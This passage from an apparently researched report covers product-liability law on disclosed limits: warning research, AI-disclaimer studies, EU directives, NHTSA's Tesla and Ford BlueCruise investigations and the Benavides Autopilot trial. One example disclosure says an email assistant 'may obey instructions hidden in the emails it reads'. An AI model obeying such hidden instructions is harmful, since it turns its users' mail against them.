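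It is hard to attribute the falls in sales to labels, because the news also covered the same dangers heavily. The bleach result could support either side, since at least two-thirds of the people remained uninformed. People who understand a warning must also remember it and act on it, so the share of accidents prevented is probably even lower than the share of people informed. In the lockout example, the warning had to prevent about 29% of crashes before the maker could reasonably omit the lockout.

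Viscusi's better argument is that warnings let people choose. Cautious people can avoid the product and others can knowingly accept the risk, whereas a design change imposes the same decision on everyone. This argument has some force for a fast car or a sharp saw. It has less when buyers learn about the gap only after paying, and none for bystanders, such as a cyclist in the next lane, who never chose the risk.

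In his dissent, Hecht also argues that it is unfair to careful users when careless ones collect damages, because the maker raises its prices and careful users pay them. He quotes a California court's warning that power saws and garden pesticides would look indefensible to jurors who ignored the instructions. Comment l mostly avoids that problem, because a saw that can't cut isn't a reasonable alternative to one that can. The fairness argument depends on being able to separate careful users from careless ones, but if Latin is right, many users are careful on some days and careless on others.

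A further difficulty, according to Hanson and Kysar, is that the company that writes the warning also writes the advertising and can profit from the biases that make people ignore warnings. They argue that sellers would have a reason to find and encourage such biases even if they were rare.

### What drivers do with warnings

Driver assistance provides some of the most direct evidence, because researchers have both questioned its users and filmed them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed regular users of three systems that require the driver to watch the road. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports the full results.

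| System | People surveyed | Comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors Super Cruise | 200 | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | 202 | 42% |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 202 | 12% |

The survey had no group of drivers who weren't warned, so it can't show how many more people would have trusted the cars without warnings. But drivers of all three systems were supposed to stay attentive, and the share who treated the car as self-driving still ranged from 12% to 53%. With samples of 200, the margin of error is at most about seven percentage points, so chance doesn't explain ProPILOT's low figure. Differences between the owners might explain part of it. For example, most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT owners were about evenly split between men and women. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*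 (2022) suggests that design and marketing may also have contributed. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song.

A dashboard message should work better than a manual. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel.

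Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated to stronger alarms fell by 64%, as drivers learned how long they could wait before responding. They also looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder. About half of the warnings came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so drivers had good reason to consider them a nuisance. With only 14 drivers, the exact percentages could easily have been different, but the study shows how drivers can respond to a warning without paying much attention to the road.

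Changing the controls may do more. Some systems stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction, while others switch off (IIHS, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*). In a survey of 1,260 owners, users of systems that stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel (Autobody News, *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*). These are again drivers' own reports, from people who chose their cars. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated 11 of 14 systems poor for their safeguards against misuse and inattention.

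### Do AI disclaimers change what people do?

Many chatbots display a permanent line of small text saying that the system can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, labelled as ChatGPT's, and could change their answer. A randomly chosen half saw a prominent warning beside the argument. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

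The trial is weaker evidence against warnings than its title suggests. Its margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a change. The students were also sceptical to begin with, so a warning could do little to reduce their trust. They gave the advice about half the weight that people had given to advice in earlier studies.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested 400 people on tasks in which the AI's advice was sometimes plainly wrong. They answered questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures, such as the number of chickpeas. Some saw a disclaimer with each answer, some saw the uncertain words highlighted, and some saw advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three measures reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong advice, in at least some settings. But they generally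 didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants grew more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user who can't tell which are right accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong ones. The user accepts 18 wrong answers and rejects 8 right ones. If a disclaimer lowers both acceptance rates to 70%, the user accepts 14 wrong answers and rejects 24 right ones. A researcher who measured only overreliance would report an improvement, even though the user rejected 16 more right answers while accepting only 4 fewer wrong ones.

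Specific information seems to help users more than general warnings do. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources. When it added an explanation, they relied more on its answers, right or wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this and similar research and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They thought it more promising to tell people where a system tends to fail. This had helped users catch errors in three kinds of task, although few studies have tried it.

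Even extensive training may not be enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those offered ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered correct advice. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

There is also little support so far for the popular theory that disclaimers backfire by making an AI system seem honest. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) offers a few comments from a survey of 52 people, in which the placement of a disclaimer made no significant difference. The survey is more useful as a caution against relying on people's own reports of how much a disclaimer influenced them. People who saw a banner rated its influence at 3.26 out of 5 on average, while people who saw no disclaimer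 still gave an average rating of 3.12.

These results support comment l's assumption about people, at least for general disclaimers. They are weaker evidence about specific warnings that appear at the moment of danger with instructions for the user. Providing correct information elsewhere may not help a company much either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer even though the right information was on another part of its website.

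### When a maker's own records become evidence

Writing a gap down can also hurt the company. Someone suing for negligence must show that the company knew or should have known about the danger, and the company's files are often the best proof. Martinez's lawyers used the minutes of two 1972 trade association meetings where members discussed reports of people fitting tyres to wheels half an inch too large. They also used a 1976 test request from B.F. Goodrich, which later merged with another company to form Uniroyal Goodrich. It recorded that a mismatched tyre had exploded and that its bead wire had broken where the testers expected. The stated aim of the test was to produce evidence for lawsuits over broken beads.

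The jury also heard about 34 other suits over mismatched Goodrich tyres. It found gross negligence and awarded $11.5 million in punitive damages on top of $5.5 million in compensation. But a lower appeals court cancelled the punitive award because it saw no evidence of gross negligence. So a company can know about a danger without showing the disregard for safety that punitive damages require, and a prominent warning can help show that it took the danger seriously.

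A system card gives a developer less of this protection. A plaintiff can quote the card to prove that the developer knew about a weakness and then argue that no ordinary user would have read it.

Companies might respond by testing less and publishing less. Whether that saves them money depends on their alternatives. Suppose a weakness will cause $20 million of harm, and the developer will be liable even if it never tests, because a court will decide that it should have. Fixing the weakness costs $5 million and prevents the harm. If the developer finds the weakness and doesn't fix it, it also faces a 10% chance of $100 million in punitive damages, which adds $10 million to its expected costs.

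| What the developer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $20 million |
| Tests and fixes the weakness | $5 million, plus the cost of the test |
| Tests and leaves the weakness | $30 million, plus the cost of the test |

When a fix exists, the developer does best by looking for the problem and repairing it. When no fix exists, the middle row no longer applies and not looking becomes cheaper. The incentive not to look is even stronger if the plaintiff can't prove that the developer should have tested, because then not looking costs nothing. This could easily happen with AI, because few tests are established enough for a court to say that every careful company would have run them.

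The argument leaves out some benefits of testing. A developer that finds a weakness it can't fix can still restrict the feature, warn users specifically or delay the release, and juries may be reluctant to punish a developer that did. Still, the worry is reasonable for the weaknesses that outsiders most need to hear about. The federal rule that usually keeps later repairs out of evidence gives developers little protection, because many courts don't apply it to the test reports that led to those repairs.

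Lawmakers could protect candid reports directly. Under a 2005 federal law, for instance, hospitals can report errors to patient safety organisations, and those reports generally can't be used as evidence in court. But an injured person may then lose the best proof available, and in an AI case there may be very little other proof.

### Two European rules on disclosure

Under European law, the effect of disclosing a gap depends on whether the issue is what the consumer paid for or how dangerous the system is. The Digital Content Directive (Directive 2019/770) covers what the consumer paid for. Since January 2022, it has required software and digital services sold to consumers to have the quality, performance and security that are normal for their type and that consumers can reasonably expect. If they don't, the customer can demand a correction and, failing that, a lower price or an end to the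 contract.

The exception in Article 8(5) resembles comment j but is much stricter. It excuses a shortfall only if the seller specifically told the consumer, when they made the contract, that a particular characteristic fell below the normal standard, and the consumer expressly and separately accepted that shortfall. Ticking a separate box can be enough, but a clause in the general terms can't. The warning "AI can make mistakes" would very likely fail this test because it doesn't identify any characteristic. "This assistant may obey instructions hidden in the emails it reads" comes much closer to passing. A parallel directive on the sale of goods, which covers software built into a car, has the same exception.

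Ticking a separate box is better evidence that a customer accepted the gap than that they understood it. It also affects only the customer's rights under the contract. Anyone the software injures can still sue under the Product Liability Directive, under which a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The EU's AI Act is consistent with comment l on safety. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. They must then add controls for the risks they can't eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe the system's limitations, including its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances, such as misuse, in which it could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that fully describes a gap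 has complied with Article 13 but may still have broken Article 9 if it could have removed the gap through design.

These instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, not to the job applicant it rejects. The high-risk category includes software for hiring and credit scoring, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices, but it also leaves out a great deal. Cars fall under their own approval rules, which the Commission must adapt to the Act's requirements over time, and an ordinary spam filter or email assistant usually isn't high-risk.

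Neither article binds providers yet. Lawmakers originally set the starting dates as 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

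## When have safety regulators treated a driver-assistance limit as a defect?

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, can, without anyone suing, decide that a limit in a driver-assistance system is a safety defect. The manufacturer then has to recall the affected cars and fix them for free. NHTSA has investigated Tesla's driver assistance repeatedly since 2016. One investigation led to a recall of two million cars, three closed without a recall, and one, into how the system performs in glare and fog, is apparently still open.

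### What NHTSA has to show

A recall of this kind requires both a defect and an unreasonable risk to safety. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) explained how it would apply these requirements to automated driving technology. The bulletin doesn't have the force of law, but it mostly restates court decisions from the 1970s.

The leading decision, a 1975 case known as "Wheels", concerned General Motors pickup trucks whose wheels broke. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks. The appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. Normal operation includes "ordinary abuse", meaning neglect or misuse that the maker could reasonably have foreseen. A driver who uses a steering assistant on the wrong kind of road may therefore be using it normally in the legal sense.

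"A significant number" of failures means more than a trivial number, but it need not be a large share of the total. Whether a number is significant depends on the failure rate, how comparable parts perform, how important the part is to safe driving and how badly a failure could hurt someone. NHTSA can rely on a record of failures without finding out why the part fails. This helps with learned systems, which may have no faulty line of code to find.

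If NHTSA knows the cause, it doesn't need a record of failures. The bulletin specifically applies this to software, so a software hazard with a known cause is a defect even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A carmaker that documents why its camera fails in low sun has arguably given NHTSA the cause. On its own, this half of the test could turn many documented gaps into defects.

Many driver-assistance limits do not count as safety defects because they do not pose an unreasonable risk. To find such a risk, NHTSA has to predict that the defect will cause more than a negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths. The more serious the hazard, the fewer it has to predict. In a 1977 case about carburettors that could start engine fires, an appeals court thought that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries would be unreasonable.

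One of the bulletin's examples closely resembles Autopilot. NHTSA warned that a system might pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but doesn't adequately allow for a distracted driver having to retake it. Another example is an electronic gearshift that makes it easy for drivers to get out of the car thinking it is in park when it isn't. For that problem, NHTSA would accept either an effective warning or a car that immobilises itself when the driver's door opens.

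### 2017: a limit that every carmaker shared

NHTSA published the bulletin in September 2016, while it was investigating the Williston crash. It closed that investigation four months later without identifying a defect. Its reasons, given in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), differ between the car's automatic emergency braking and Autopilot.

The Tesla's automatic braking had not reacted to the truck crossing the road. An NHTSA-sponsored research project had tested automatic braking for crossing traffic and found in 2011 that no system could do it reliably. A crossing vehicle is in view only briefly, and a system sensitive enough to catch it would also brake unnecessarily more often. NHTSA then surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several large suppliers and found that none of their systems through the 2016 model year were designed to brake for crossing traffic. In NHTSA's track tests,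 neither the Tesla nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to crossing vehicles. NHTSA concluded that stopping for the truck was outside the system's expected performance.

This shows that Tesla's automatic braking was no worse than other manufacturers', but it doesn't show that Autopilot should have been available on a road where trucks cross. NHTSA said designers should consider restricting such systems to suitable roads, but it left the choice of road to the driver.

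NHTSA also ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or used Autopilot in the wrong conditions. NHTSA concluded that the resulting safeguards appeared to address the unreasonable risk. It mentioned that Tesla released an update after the crash that disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip if the driver ignored the warnings.

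The agency also calculated that the rate of crashes that set off an airbag fell by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer. This is weak evidence that Autosteer prevented crashes, because the figure covers all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before the installation.

Tesla's disclosures counted in its favour, although NHTSA thought they could have been more specific. BMW's manual told drivers that its cruise control does not slow down for cross traffic. Tesla's manual listed a few situations in which the car might not detect a vehicle and warned that the features could fail for many other reasons. In a footnote, NHTSA acknowledged that drivers don't always read manuals and that manufacturers have to design for inattentive drivers. Later that year, the NTSB found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the same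 crash.

### 2024: too little control over the driver

After several Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside, NHTSA opened another investigation, which it expanded in June 2022. As described in NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), its staff reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot wasn't in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

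- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to
- 145 in which the car left the road in slippery conditions
- 111 in which the driver had switched off the steering by accident and the car left the road

Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and all thirteen were in the first group.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates that in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. In 135 crashes with usable logs, 82% of the drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention, so the checks had worked as designed but had not kept the drivers attentive.

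One of the fatal crashes closely resembled the one at Williston. In July 2023, near Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y travelling at highway speed on a road with cross traffic hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer. NHTSA had mostly considered in 2017 whether the car should have braked for the truck, but now it considered whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers watching for trucks, and decided it didn't.

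NHTSA described the problem as a mismatch between weak usage controls and a system that did much of the driving. Autopilot was easy to switch on. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, it resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused and resumed by themselves. In 2017 the agency had treated the name "Autopilot" as outside its investigation, but in 2024 it wrote that the name suggests the driver is not in control, and that other makers generally use words like "assist". Comparison with other carmakers had also helped Tesla in 2017, but in 2024 NHTSA called the company an "industry outlier".

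NHTSA found that better controls could have prevented many of the 467 crashes, which could be true even if Autopilot prevented other crashes. It didn't claim that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. The count alone couldn't show that, and NHTSA admitted that it didn't know how often cars crash with Autopilot on. Tesla mostly receives automatic reports of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record. Most rival carmakers rely on customers to report crashes, so NHTSA didn't simply compare the totals.

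### Did the recall fix the problem?

NHTSA began discussing its concerns with Tesla on 16 October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). On 12 December, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 cars, and accepted in the filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's findings, Electrek (2024) reports, but agreed to send the cars a software update with more warnings. So no court had to decide whether weak usage controls are a defect under the Safety Act, the law behind NHTSA's recall powers. Recalls do not provide compensation, which is left to lawsuits such as the Benavides case over a 2019 Autopilot crash.

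In April 2024, as it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into whether Tesla's Autopilot update was adequate. By early May it knew of at least 20 crashes involving updated cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part (ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot was adequate*).

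The 20 crashes don't prove that the update failed. They happened over almost five months, while NHTSA counted 216 relevant crashes, or about 18 a month, in the last year it reviewed before the recall. But the lower rate isn't good evidence that the update worked either, because the cars didn't all receive it at once and reports can arrive late. NHTSA's own test was more troubling for Tesla because, with the driver-facing camera covered, the agency could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated driving safety, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

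By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a garage visit rarely reach so many owners. But this figure counts only cars that have the new software, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced whether the software is good enough.

### Frequent failures that hurt nobody

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 695,000 Teslas into phantom braking, which is sudden slowing for an obstacle that isn't there. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records about 25,900 reports. Typically, a car on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 mph within three seconds, and the driver ended the braking by pressing the accelerator. This often happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, citing a "low demonstrated hazard".

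The word "demonstrated" fits awkwardly with the bulletin, in which NHTSA said that it judges risk by predicting future harm. But so many reports without a crash do support a prediction. Suppose each report describes one event and every event has the same chance of causing a crash. If that chance were 1 in 8,600, the probability of seeing no crashes in 25,900 events would be

(1 − 1/8,600)^25,900 ≈ 5%

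So the true chance is probably lower. New reports had also become rare after Tesla changed the software, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

NHTSA gave similar reasons in April 2026 for closing its investigation of Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move an empty car around a car park with a phone app. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), the agency had reports of about 100 crashes among nearly 2.6 million cars. The cars had mostly bumped into things like parked vehicles, gates and garage doors at low speed, and no one was hurt. Tesla had also released several updates to help the cars better detect obstacles and blocked cameras.

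### Cameras that can't see, and drivers who don't know

The investigation into glare and fog concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable Tesla system that still requires driver supervision. FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired.

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By the time it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either didn't recognise that glare or something in the air was impairing the cameras, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

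NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the alleged defect as FSD's failure to detect its degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. This is narrower than saying the cameras should work in glare. Under that wording, Tesla could sell a car whose cameras fail in low sun if the car recognised the problem and alerted the driver in time to take over.

Tesla's fixes have become part of the evidence. On 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA, Tesla started work on an update to the detection software. Its analysis suggests the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla also said that a new way of processing the camera signal eliminates the glare problem. Eleven months later, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released this change or which cars had it. If the change works, Tesla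 will find it hard to argue that the problem can't be fixed, and owners of cars without the change will want to know why they didn't get it.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several concern the tradeoff between missed hazards and false alarms. NHTSA asks what Tesla did to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility and whether those changes affected how often FSD misses real hazards. It also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed the chime. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

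Other requests concern what drivers expect. NHTSA quotes 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Elon Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post about it struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency also asks how well customers' expectations match what FSD can do. Tesla could cite its warnings about poor visibility, but NHTSA can compare them with the company's public statements from the same time.

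NHTSA's engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall, covers about 3.2 million Teslas. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a decision since.

### What separates these cases?

The number of failures doesn't explain the different outcomes.

| Investigation | Cars covered | Incidents counted | Fatal crashes | Cars per incident | Decision |
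|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing traffic (PE16-007) | 43,781 | The Williston crash, which prompted the case | 1 | 43,781 | Closed in January 2017 |
| Driver attention (EA22002) | 2,031,220 | 467 crashes | 13 | 4,350 | Recall in December 2023 |
| Smart Summon (PE24033) | About 2.6 million | About 100 crashes | 0 | 26,000 | Closed in April 2026 |
| Phantom braking (PE22002) | 695,000 | About 25,900 reports, no crashes | 0 | 27 | Closed in June 2026 |
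| Glare and fog (PE24031, now EA26002) | About 2.4 million at the upgrade | 9 crashes | 1 | 268,000 | Upgraded in March 2026 |

Per car, phantom braking was reported about 10,000 times as often as the crashes in glare and fog. NHTSA still closed the phantom braking case and upgraded the one about the crashes. This is consistent with "Wheels", because a failure that can kill someone is significant at a much lower rate than one that startles the driver.

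Severity depends partly on whether a person notices the failure in time. Drivers feel phantom braking at once and can override it by pressing the accelerator. In the Autopilot crashes, many drivers had stopped watching the road, and in glare they may not realise that the system can no longer detect what is ahead. The recall and the glare investigation both concern a missing safeguard to protect drivers from a known limit. The engineering standard ISO 21448 treats foreseeable inattention in much the same way.

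Timing and other manufacturers' products also affected NHTSA's decisions. In 2017 it had one fatal crash to explain, and no manufacturer's automatic braking could have prevented it. By 2023 it had hundreds of crashes and could point to rivals with better controls. But when regulators judge a system by comparing it with its rivals, a dangerous gap can pass as normal as long as every company has it.

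When NHTSA closed the crossing-traffic and phantom-braking cases, it said each time that closing a case is not a finding that the car has no defect, and it reserved the right to act later. This can matter, because the Autopilot recall covered Teslas going back to 2012 and so presumably included many of the cars that NHTSA had investigated and decided not to act on in 2017.

### Ford's cruise control above 65 mph

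Ford's partial automation system, BlueCruise, has a hands-free mode that works on mapped highways at up to 80 mph. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es in this mode hit stationary vehicles, killing one person in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers the investigation.

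Both cars were travelling at more than 70 mph. Ford had designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it would not slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors had never detected moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for one of these on a highway could cause a crash.

The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it didn't mention this cut-off. A driver could easily have assumed that the car would slow down, because below 65 mph it could. This differs from the problem at Williston, where Autopilot was running on a road that Tesla's manual advised against. Ford's cut-off applied on the highways it had designed the hands-free mode for.

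Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, and according to the manual, it could detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach. But Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect current systems to detect a stopped vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these, at night and at highway speed. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 42 feet away, and the system's confidence that it was a threat was too low to trigger braking.

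The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and probably looking at a phone. But the NTSB also listed the San Antonio car's inability to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor, and it said Ford had contributed to the Philadelphia crash by letting BlueCruise run at such an excessive speed.

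Ford had some of the usage controls that NHTSA found lacking in Tesla's cars. Software limited hands-free driving to suitable highways, and a camera tracked the driver's eyes. The system warned drivers after they looked away for five seconds, but a brief glance at the road restarted the count. When investigators had a person hold a phone above the steering wheel and look at it, the system recorded that person as watching the road.

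In letters sent on 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to correct these weaknesses, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and limit speeding more strictly. It didn't ask Ford to remove the 65 mph cut-off or explain it in the manual, but it asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on maximum speeds for such systems. It also asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation.

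None of this is a finding that the Mach-E is defective. The NTSB can't order a recall, and its requests to Ford concern only new vehicles. If NHTSA found a defect, Ford would have to fix cars that people already own.

NHTSA is conducting its own investigation of 129,222 Mach-Es, which it upgraded to an engineering analysis in January 2025 (NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025)). According to the journalist Graham Hope, the agency said the system's limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night "appear to be factors" in the collisions. NHTSA knew of four frontal collisions, two of them fatal, when it wrote to Ford in June 2025 (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025)). Ford replied in August 2025 and later amended some of its answers. No outcome appears to be public. The decision could show how far good usage controls protect a company that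 chose to leave a capability gap and didn't clearly disclose it.

### When a new standard turns a limit into a violation

NHTSA can also recall a car that doesn't meet a federal safety standard. It then has to prove only that the car falls short of the standard, not that there is a pattern of failures or an unreasonable risk. A company can ask to be excused from the recall if the shortfall has no real effect on safety.

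In May 2024 NHTSA issued a standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127. As of the NTSB's March 2026 report, the compliance date for most new cars and other light vehicles was 1 September 2029. At up to 62 mph, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the standard doesn't specify how much they must slow the car. These requirements also apply at night.

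Emergency braking did not activate in either BlueCruise crash. For a 2022 Mach-E, the NTSB considered this a likely limit of the technology at the time. A car built after the deadline that failed to brake in the same conditions would probably violate the standard, regardless of any warnings in its manual.

Braking could save lives even when it doesn't prevent a crash. The NTSB estimated that a car able to stop in time from 62 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the same distance from 74 mph. It cited research in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. But the standard doesn't require a car travelling at 74 mph to start braking that early, so the actual benefit could be much smaller.

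The standard doesn't cover everything that went wrong in these crashes. It applies to emergency braking, so a carmaker could still design its cruise control to ignore stopped vehicles above 65 mph. Its tests for collisions with other vehicles involve only a vehicle ahead that is stopped, moving slowly or braking. A new car in 2030 could therefore comply and still fail to brake for a truck crossing its path, as the Tesla did at Williston.

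## What have courts decided about Autopilot's disclosed limits?

NHTSA can make a carmaker repair its cars, but people hurt in a crash have to sue for compensation. Tesla has settled most of the suits over fatal Autopilot crashes before trial. In 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered it to pay $243 million in *Benavides v. Tesla*, even though the driver admitted he hadn't been looking at the road and had used Autopilot on a kind of road the manual excluded. Tesla has appealed.

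### A dropped phone on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S from Boca Raton to his home near Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone during a call and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

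The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed. Card Sound Road has two undivided lanes and almost no lighting. According to the manual, Autosteer was for use "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". The wording nearly matches the Williston car's manual and is no clearer here, since many people would call a road like this a highway. But the car's software identified the road as neither a highway nor a limited-access road, and therefore capped Autopilot's speed at 45 mph.

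McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster, and the car kept steering. The car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed it. He hit the Tahoe 66 seconds later. Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet. At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so a driver watching the road would have had roughly 11 seconds to react.

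Tesla also knew how McGee drove. In the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. Each lockout, which Tesla called a strikeout, lasted until he put the car in park and back into drive, and he often pulled over to do that. He had already been locked out once on this trip.

His testimony helped both sides. He said he knew the car would not stop for stop signs and that he was responsible for driving safely. He also said he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

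### What the judge left to the jury

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the claims about design and warnings go to trial. She found enough evidence that Autopilot's defects had been a "substantial factor" in the injuries, according to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025). McGee's admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

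Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* identifies two design theories that survived. One was that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and the other was that Tesla did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, suggested switching Autosteer off for a week after three strikeouts. The plaintiffs also argued, before and at the trial, that the car should have braked for the Tahoe or warned McGee about it.

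The failure-to-warn claim survived partly because drivers might find it hard to learn Autopilot's risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen. The complaint was therefore about the placement of Tesla's warnings as well as their content.

Florida's test for a defective design has been uncertain, but Bloom's order lets a plaintiff rely on the consumer-expectation test, the risk-utility test or both. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had created the expectation that Autopilot would protect people from careless driving. A Florida statute also requires jurors to consider the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the company made the product, which in this case was 2019.

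### How $329 million became $243 million

The trial began on 14 July. The eight jurors deliberated for less than a day and decided against Tesla on 1 August. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*, they blamed Tesla's technology for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and for not warning him that the road was ending.

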